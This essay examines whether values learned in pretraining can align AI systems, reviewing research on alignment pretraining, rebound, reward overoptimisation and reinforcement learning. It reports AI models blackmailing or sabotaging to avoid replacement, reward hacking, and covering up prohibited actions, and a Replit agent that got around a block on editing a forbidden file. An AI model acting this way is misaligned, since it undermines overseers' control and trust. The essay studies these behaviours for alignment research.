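$$U=\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}$$

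The three terms stand for conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a particular balance between the two. The weights ω show which of these matters most to the speaker.

The researchers tracked the weights through eight training runs, covering every combination of two starting models, two preference datasets and two algorithms. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. A dataset that stressed accuracy raised the weight on information in both models, but Qwen kept a higher weight than Llama throughout. However, preference training made only one pass through the data, and the lasting difference could come from the models' earlier instruction tuning rather than pretraining.

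Later training can also change a disposition that nobody meant to change. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, October 2026) trained four base models on one value at a time, using values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and measured how this affected 65 others. Comparing the descriptions of two values barely predicted these side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Comparing the model's internal activations when it applied the values raised the correlation to 0.45. A correlation of 0.45 is useful, but far too low to guarantee that a good disposition will survive training on something else.

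### Resistance and rebound

*Alignment Pretraining* cites earlier evidence that models revert to what they learned in pretraining. It comes from Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, who compare a trained model to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the springs, the stiffer one stretches less. A large dataset corresponds to a stiff spring, so further fine-tuning should disturb what the model learned from pretraining much less than what it learned from a small alignment dataset:

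$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1\approx|D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ is the alignment data, and Δ is the change in the KL divergence between the model's output and each dataset. If D₁ is 1,000 times as large as D₂, fine-tuning that increases the divergence from D₁ by 0.001 will increase the divergence from D₂ by about 1.

The theorem behind this formula assumes a model trained on all the data together, but developers train in stages, and recent data can have much more influence than its share of the total suggests. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, an assumption that Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

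One experiment tested resistance using copies of a model saved at three points during fine-tuning. It trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. The later copies had a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for one model on safety data.

A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean the model changed more easily, because loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, and the two directions used different text. Even the earliest copy had already been fine-tuned, so the experiment measured a return to an earlier stage of fine-tuning and only indirectly a return to pretrained behaviour.

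To test rebound, the researchers first fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers were safer before the unsafe training, but their scores then fell faster and ended lower. The researchers found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models pretrained on more text.

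These results are good evidence that a small amount of harmful data can undo safety training. They are weaker evidence that the model is returning to its pretrained behaviour, because the second round of data directly taught the unsafe behaviour. Fine-tuning on neutral text would be a better test, because if the old behaviour returned, the new examples could not have taught it.

If models do rebound towards their pretraining, this could help developers as well as harm them, because a model with a good alignment prior would drift back towards good behaviour. Tice and colleagues' results from fine-tuning on harmless tasks are consistent with this, though they tested only one small family of models.

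### Shaping dispositions before post-training

Researchers had tried to influence behaviour through pretraining well before these experiments. Tomek Korbak, later the first author of OpenAI's midtraining study, led the 2023 paper *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. It marked text with control sequences so that a model could learn from undesirable text while also learning that it was undesirable. *Safety Pretraining*, from 2025, paraphrased such text to put it in context. Both methods keep some bad text in the training data, which fits the surprising benefit of documents about misaligned AI.

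Anthropic later combined documents with conventional safety training. Its Claude 4 models sometimes used blackmail in fictional scenarios where they faced replacement. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations: the safety training had rewarded this behaviour by mistake, other training had generalised badly, or the safety training had not covered agent tasks. In the last case, the model would fall back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do in a dramatic story.

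They favour the last explanation. Reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour in their experiments, which would be surprising if rewards had caused it. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a sabotage scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had mainly shaped the Claude persona.

In a more direct test, the researchers changed the prior itself by training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories in which an AI acts in accordance with Claude's constitution, then fine-tuning it on general chat transcripts. None of the stories targeted the test scenarios. The model misbehaved significantly less often than one given only the chat transcripts. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a larger set of stories and documents about the constitution.

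The advantage also lasted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on constitution documents, then trained them all on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead. This is a fairly easy test of persistence, because the rewards encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. Rewards that encouraged cheating would be a harder test, and the researchers don't claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat.

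These results conflict with OpenAI's less than they first appear to. Blackmail was the chat test on which OpenAI's aligned documents produced better results than its misaligned ones. Unlike OpenAI's documents, Anthropic's described one particular assistant and gave reasons for its choices. Anthropic's later training also included conversations about harmlessness. Too little text is a less likely explanation for OpenAI's weak results, because 14 million tokens were enough to produce an effect at Anthropic.

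Including reasons in the training examples seems to matter in ordinary fine-tuning too. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well on these scenarios and better on a broader assessment.

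Early documents can also have a lasting effect by changing what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this by training two copies of a Llama base model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. One copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations that expressed these preferences, such as favouring cream cheese over Brie. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

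The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese conversations, so a researcher who tested the models straight after midtraining would underestimate what the documents had done. Documents followed by fine-tuning also worked on scenarios in which an agent could do harm to avoid being replaced, reducing misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither step alone reduced it nearly as much.

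The benefit may shrink as later training grows. Li and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With the most data, and with written reasoning included in the examples, one of the models did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions had almost stopped misbehaving by then, so the test could no longer reveal a difference, though a harder one might.

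Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but its researchers still don't regard the problem as solved. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions. Evidently, a disposition from either pretraining or later training can look secure in chat and still fail when the model works as an agent.

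## The argument for relying on pretrained values, premise by premise

If a language model has already learned from human writing what people care about, developers may only have to get it to act on that knowledge. Several researchers have defended or attacked parts of this idea, and together the parts make the following argument:

1. Predicting human text requires a model of what people value.
2. Post-training can direct an AI system's behaviour by that model with little data.
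3. What then directs the behaviour is the intended concept, and not a close substitute such as rater approval or popular opinion.
4. Optimising for this concept does not seek out the cases where the model is wrong about it.
5. All of this stays true as reinforcement learning grows and models exceed the people they learned from.

The conclusion is that developers can rely on pretrained values to align AI systems, including systems more capable than people. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but disagreement increases further down the list.

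### What predicting text teaches a model about values

To predict how a family quarrel over an inheritance will continue, a model has to infer what each relative wants and which arguments the others will find shameful. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a well-known pessimist about AI, accepts this. In a comment on Matthew Barnett's post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he wrote that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting "what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down".

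It is less clear whether a model holds this knowledge in a form that developers can use. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, illustrates the problem in *Alignment By Default* (2020) with a computer simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict everything they do, so in a sense it would contain their values, but nobody could say which part of it represented those values. A molecular simulation of a forest would have the same problem with trees. But neural networks trained to predict often represent trees very simply, with a single neuron or one direction in their activations.

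Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises the features of a thing that affect what is far away from it. An oak's size and shape have a predictable effect on someone across the field, but the exact positions of its molecules don't. A network can't keep track of every molecule, so it has to use such summaries. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values too.

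The obvious objection is that values are not enough like trees for Wentworth's argument to work. Values are not objects, and the people who hold them disagree with one another and often with themselves. Wentworth has since explained that he is confident only that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He is agnostic about whether "human values" is one too.

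That is a much weaker claim, because a model could have clear concepts of pain, freedom and friendship without a single concept of how people weigh them against one another. It also fits the evidence better. Base models predict widely shared moral judgements well, but they are poor at detecting small differences in how pleasant two situations are, and chat models reproduce differences between countries badly. The first premise therefore holds for the broad outlines of what people value but is doubtful for the details.

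### Whether a short message can point to human values

Early writing on AI risk often imagined a programmer who states a goal and leaves something out. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, but doesn't specify that she should get there alive. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods. These stories suggested that people would have to write down everything they cared about, and that they would fail to do so.

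Barnett argued that GPT-4 had weakened this fear because it generally did what users meant rather than what they literally said, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He concluded that developers had, or would soon have, a system that could judge outcomes about as well as an average person and report its judgements in plain text. He distinguished this from understanding human values, since a system that understood them might still lie about them or stay silent. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

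Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, answered that they had worried about getting an AI to care about human wishes and had never doubted that it could understand them. Yudkowsky distinguished getting a "shape" into an AI's predictions, which he considered easy in theory, from getting it into the AI's preferences. On this view, the complexity of human wishes mattered because it made the second task harder.

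Barnett replied that he had never accused them of doubting that an AI would understand people. A third participant then summarized the dispute in terms Barnett accepted. In this summary, Yudkowsky argues that human values are a small and complicated target, so an AI won't come to care about them by chance. Barnett's point is that a very short message, such as "call GPT and ask it what is good", is now enough to roughly specify that target.

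The length of the message matters because each preference comparison supplies at most about one bit. A goal that takes a million bits to describe from scratch would need at least a million comparisons, but picking one of a million concepts that a model already has takes only 20 bits.

One critic replied that an instruction to "dial a random phone number" and ask what's good is also short, and nobody thinks it would solve alignment. A defender of Barnett's view objected that a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the system and share all its information. This answers the telephone comparison, but a system that consults either judge may still learn to get a favorable answer by choosing what the judge sees.

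Bensinger asked how, concretely, good language understanding would help people control a superintelligence. One suggestion was to make systems think aloud in text that people can read. He agreed that such ideas open up research, but denied that they solve a major part of the problem.

Some texts support Barnett's account of the history. Soares wrote in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". So the MIRI researchers did expect it to be hard to obtain a usable statement of human values, although they expected other parts of the problem to be harder. A year after making his argument, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated his main point, which was that people had feared an AI would pursue a flawed goal to its literal extreme, but current language models usually act on what the user intended.

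The second premise is well supported for present-day assistants. Moderate amounts of data turn a base model into a system that follows instructions sensibly, although preferences that aren't salient to the model, such as a taste for poems about the sun, still have to be stated explicitly. It is harder to say whether the result counts as caring. One participant in the 2023 discussion asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Part of the answer is that predicting a value differs from being disposed to act on it, and researchers can test dispositions.

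Another participant, Vojta Kovarik, suggested dropping the issue. He thought that current models do care about our preferences, and that the doubt is whether powerful ones would do so robustly. That would require them to have no competing aims, to generalise to what people want rather than to whatever earns approval, and to keep working under much more optimisation. The remaining premises cover these three requirements.

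### The intended concept and its substitutes

Preference labels are meant to approximate human values, but they record what some people chose under some conditions. A reward model can fit the labels by tracking what people value or by tracking what leads raters to choose a particular label. The first is better, and Wentworth suggested that it could happen if the pretrained network already has a simple representation of human values and the labels are too noisy to reveal exactly how raters behave. Training may then settle on the existing representation, and the system would use human values to approximate the labels.

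For this to work, the data must be good enough to identify human values but too poor to reveal the raters' habits. Wentworth warned that there may be no such range of data quality. He gave no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how one could appear and disappear. Suppose training picks the concept with the lowest score, where the score is a fixed penalty for singling out the concept plus the average loss per label. A participant in the discussion of Barnett's post observed that the penalty depends on how complex the goal is given what the model already knows. The figures below are invented.

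| Concept | Fixed cost | Loss per label | Total, 300 labels | Total, 1,000 labels | Total, 3,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers are better | 0 | 0.60 | 180 | 600 | 1,800 |
| What people value | 50 | 0.50 | 200 | 550 | 1,550 |
| What raters approve of | 150 | 0.45 | 285 | 600 | 1,500 |

With 300 labels, the model learns to reward length. With 1,000 it learns what people value, and with 3,000 it learns what raters approve of, because by then the small gains on each label add up to outweigh that concept's greater complexity. If rater approval had a fixed complexity penalty of only 70, the model would never learn what people value. It would learn to reward length up to about 470 labels and rater approval after that.

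Real training doesn't minimise this total exactly, but the example shows a tension in the argument. More labels normally improve a reward model, but here, past a certain point, the model learns more about the raters from them and becomes less accurate about what people value.

Pretraining text also contains many examples of people seeking approval, so rater approval is probably not a hard concept for a language model to learn. The substitutes in earlier experiments were also easy to learn: copied sentences in summaries, agreement with the user, and political leaning in place of truth.

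Wentworth gave this step a 10% to 20% chance of success if a simple representation of human values exists. He gave that assumption a 70% chance, so the combined chance is 7% to 14%, which he rounded to about 10% for the near term and halved for the long term. Barnett's optimism and Wentworth's pessimism are compatible, since Wentworth also expected prediction to produce a usable concept of human values and mainly doubted that training would select it.

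Developers can improve on these odds by looking for cases in which the substitute and the intended concept differ, and adding labels there. Wentworth expected some trial and error of this kind, but it also caused his main worry. If developers keep the systems that seem to do what people want, they select for the appearance of good behaviour, and a system that deceives them passes as easily as an honest one.

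Yudkowsky objects on different grounds. He thinks a model of how people talk about morality is the wrong target for a very powerful system. He would rather instil corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) or a preference for having little impact, and he thinks these are missing from the training text because people don't have such values. Someone in the same discussion replied that people do write about these ideas, and that corrigibility is roughly an elaboration of "keep doing what these people say". The reply seems right about the concept, but a base model has seen mostly descriptions of corrigibility, which are different from text written by people who are corrigible.

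### What optimisation does to a small error

Optimising against a reward model can go wrong even if the model has learned the intended concept almost perfectly. Optimisation favours outputs with high scores, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. As the search gets harder, overrated outputs make up a larger share of the results. Researchers call this overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

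*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the base model produces them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to a spurious feature. To complete the example, let the spurious feature be 1 for the rare output and 0 for the others, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The formula for the best attainable model gives the following results.

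| Weight of the KL penalty (β) | Share of the rare output | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

A little optimisation helps because the reward mostly tracks quality on ordinary outputs. With more optimisation, the model produces the worst output most of the time. Someone who had checked the reward model only on the base model's typical outputs would have found it reliable.

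Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring true human preferences at every stage would have taken far too many labels, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human. It labelled the data for smaller proxy reward models, and the researchers then optimised against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of many samples. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning it followed the formula

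$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. The gold score is back at its starting level when log d = a/b. At that point d is 2.7 times its value at the peak, so the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. A developer who trained that far past the peak would have lost everything the training had gained, while the proxy reported steady progress.

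Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin before training completes one pass through the preference data, and it appears across methods and model sizes.

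Newer forms of reward have the same weakness. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On a medical test unlike the training questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and was lower by step 600, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

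*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in models that work with images as well as text, training against imperfect rewards creates new failures rather than merely failing to remove existing ones. Some models learned to refuse harmless requests, and others settled on a template that scored well whatever the input was. The failures were especially common among the answers whose scores had improved most clearly over the fine-tuned starting model.

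These results are strong evidence against the fourth premise as a general claim, though they come from reward models with ordinary flaws. Defenders can point to possible remedies. The simplest is to optimise less, with a larger β or an earlier stop, but this also limits what the system can gain. Another is to score each output with several reward models and use the lowest score. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that this can reduce overoptimisation substantially. But even ensembles whose members had different pretraining did not eliminate it, because all the members shared some errors. Shared errors are to be expected if the members all learned from much the same human text.

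The most interesting remedy is to let the pretrained values limit how far the system pursues a goal. People disapprove of carrying one goal to extremes, so, as one defender of Barnett's view said, a system that has learned human values should disapprove too. But this disapproval is itself a judgement by an imperfect model. A search for high scores will find extreme outputs that the model doesn't classify as extreme, just as it will find outputs that the model wrongly rates as kind.

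Soares made the related point to Barnett that knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre is much easier than identifying concepts that are safe to optimise very hard. Barnett answered that GPT-4 could identify such concepts nearly as well as ordinary people, and asked Soares what people could do here that models soon couldn't. Soares replied that ordinary people can't identify them either, at least not directly. If he is right, human-level moral judgement isn't good enough to be a target of strong optimisation, even if a model has learned it faithfully.

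### Imitation, reinforcement learning and superhuman systems

A system that imitates people doesn't search for high scores, so it largely avoids the problem of overoptimisation. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks this is why current language models are fairly safe. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he points out that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. A model trained on text in which people comfort a crying friend produces comforting words in such situations, and not as a means of getting something from the friend. Kind behaviour in human text is seldom the first step of a betrayal, and a model that imitates the text inherits this pattern.

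Byrnes divides a base model's behaviour into three types: kind behaviour that stays kind, kind behaviour that would turn into betrayal if the opportunity arose, and behaviour that is grumpy or incoherent. Suppose, with invented figures, that these make up 60%, 3% and 37%. Training on human preferences removes the third type. Raters can't tell the first two apart, so their ratio stays at 20 to 1, and they now make up about 95% and 5%. Training on tasks with checkable answers then rewards success by any means. If each round multiplied the odds of the treacherous type by 1.1, the two would be about equally common after 32 rounds.

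Nobody has measured these quantities, and Byrnes presents his version only as an oversimplified diagram. Part of his evidence is that systems trained purely by reinforcement learning have long exploited loopholes in their reward. One such system paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. He also cites reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

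How soon this should worry anyone depends on how much of a model comes from reinforcement learning. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes argues that this share is still small. Even if reinforcement learning took half of training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information that training puts into the model. In an earlier illustration, he supposed that a difficult proof has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after all later stages. By this measure, pretraining contributes 156 bits of improvement and the later stages contribute 8, so about 95% of the improvement comes from pretraining.

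A commenter objected that some bits of information matter far more to alignment than others. Thousands of facts about bakeries have no bearing on it, while changing a model's goals might take very little information. Byrnes largely agreed but argued that pretraining is still relevant to goals. A base model that continues "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat has learned something close to a human goal, which becomes a goal in practice when the model can use tools.

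The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes nearly the opposite view in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, calling pretraining a "minority influence" on a model's alignment. Claude 4 didn't behave like the robots of science fiction, although its training text included many of them. It did seem to share its developer's interest in altruism and animal welfare, which most writers on the internet do not. The group expected training on reasoning and agent tasks to grow from 1–10% of compute to half by 2026, and to orient models towards success. As an early sign, it describes an agent from the software company Replit that edited a file it had been told to leave alone. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a script to get around this, then tried to persuade users to make the edit.

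Byrnes's estimate is far from the AI Futures Project's largely because he counts information and the group counts compute. Neither quantity measures values, and the group concedes that it knows of no formal argument connecting a stage's share of compute with its share of a model's values. Both still expect more reinforcement learning to make models more ruthless. If the AI Futures Project is right, the fifth premise is already failing. If Byrnes is right, a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning has caused visible problems, which he considers a bad sign for models that receive much more.

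The evidence that pretraining matters is stronger than the AI Futures Project allowed. The group relied on an experiment by Hu and colleagues at Anthropic. Training Claude on documents that described it as a habitual cheat made it cheat more, but post-training removed most of the effect. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* had argued that text predicting bad goals in AI could help produce them, and Tice and colleagues later made a base model much less misaligned by training it on documents about well-behaved AI. However, OpenAI found no such benefit on agent tasks, where reinforcement learning is growing fastest.

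A reader of the AI Futures Project's post also suggested that the two training stages explain different parts of a chatbot's behaviour. It may flatter people because raters like friendly answers, but related behaviour, such as encouraging someone to stop taking their medication, may come from flatterers in the pretraining text. This agrees with the studies of emergent misalignment, and it means that pretraining can shape behaviour even when a reward sets the overall direction.

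*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that imitation will no longer keep the most capable AI systems safe once they greatly exceed people. If language models continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, Byrnes expects them to stay near what people already know until some other kind of AI overtakes them. If developers instead find a way to take language models far beyond human knowledge, he thinks the models would have to search for whatever achieves a goal, and that such a search would be ruthless unless somebody finds out how to prevent that.

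Commenters challenged both halves of this argument. They argued that people invented writing and science without instructions, so a sufficiently good imitation of people should be able to invent too, with human social instincts intact. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed box. To make progress, he argued, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up, so they would have to select ideas by their results. Over the centuries, this selection would dilute the influence of human text.

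Language models have produced new results on open mathematical problems, including the unit distance conjecture in geometry. Byrnes answers that mathematicians can follow such results with concepts they already have. Even so, the results make the first half of his dilemma less convincing, because a system can evidently do a great deal that no person had managed while staying within human concepts. They provide little evidence about the second half, because a program or an expert can check mathematical answers, and success in mathematics doesn't show how a system would treat people who stood in its way.

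The best reply to Byrnes is that a goal-seeking system built on a model that imitates humans might seek human-like goals. Reinforcement learning would then make the assistant better at pursuing what it already cares about. Nothing rules this out, and inoculation prompting shows that developers can reduce the damage from rewarded cheating, as Byrnes acknowledges. But the reply holds only if the rewards do not work against the values the system starts with, and rewards for finishing tasks do work against them if a less scrupulous system finishes more of them.

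### Whether human-like values would be good enough

The argument also assumes that the values in human text are worth relying on. The text that teaches a model about kindness also contains propaganda, fraud and instructions for torture. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, made death threats, and according to Byrnes it had been trained entirely by imitation. He still regards the chatbot's behaviour as a human sort of madness and prefers it to the single-minded pursuit of a score.

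Human text condemns cruelty as well as recording it, which partly answers this objection. If a model's training text includes histories of slavery, it also includes the writing of abolitionists, and post-training can select a character who agrees with them. This helps most where the condemnation is widespread. Where most people in the training text share a prejudice, a model that has learned popular opinion will reproduce it. To correct for this, the model would need to have learned the intended concept instead, which is something like what people would endorse after reflection. Some reward models give low scores to words for minority groups, which suggests that preference data can also make prejudice worse.

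Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand more than human-level moral judgement, and he noted that Yudkowsky's own minimum for an aligned superintelligence was modest, requiring only that it not kill nearly everyone. Most people would meet this standard today, but they also have limited power, depend on others and can expect to answer for what they do. Human text contains few examples of people who could ignore everyone else, and the rulers who came closest often behaved terribly. There is therefore little evidence of how an ordinary person's values would guide a system with far greater power, and most of that evidence is discouraging.

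Soares also distinguished people from a model of people. He was willing to suppose that sufficiently careful humans, given time, could work out what is worth pursuing. He expected a much worse result from asking a language model's imitation of those humans, because small errors in imitating their reflection would grow as it continued. A model that judges today's questions nearly as well as a person may diverge widely from human judgment on questions nobody has yet considered.

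### Which premises the conclusion needs

How much of the argument must be true depends on how developers plan to use pretrained values. If they only want a base model to label ordinary conversations, with people checking a sample of the labels, the model must know what people value and its labels must track the intended concept in the cases that matter. Overoptimisation is manageable because training against those labels can stop early. The behaviour of superhuman systems is irrelevant to this use.

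The claim that little data is enough is the easiest to give up, because a large developer could buy a hundred times as many comparisons if directing a model's behaviour required them. Cheap post-training makes the argument more attractive, but it does not affect whether the values are right.

For systems more capable than people, the conclusion depends on the claim that training selects the intended concept. If training selects rater approval instead, greater ability makes the system better at winning approval, and people become less able to notice when approval and the intended concept differ. The conclusion also depends on the values lasting through much more reinforcement learning, because that is how developers are making systems more capable.

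Safety under optimisation is essential for the same systems. A developer could do without it by optimising only weakly, but that is hard to combine with reinforcement learning at the scale now used for the most capable models. Of the three claims, researchers have measured this one most directly, and the results mostly count against it.
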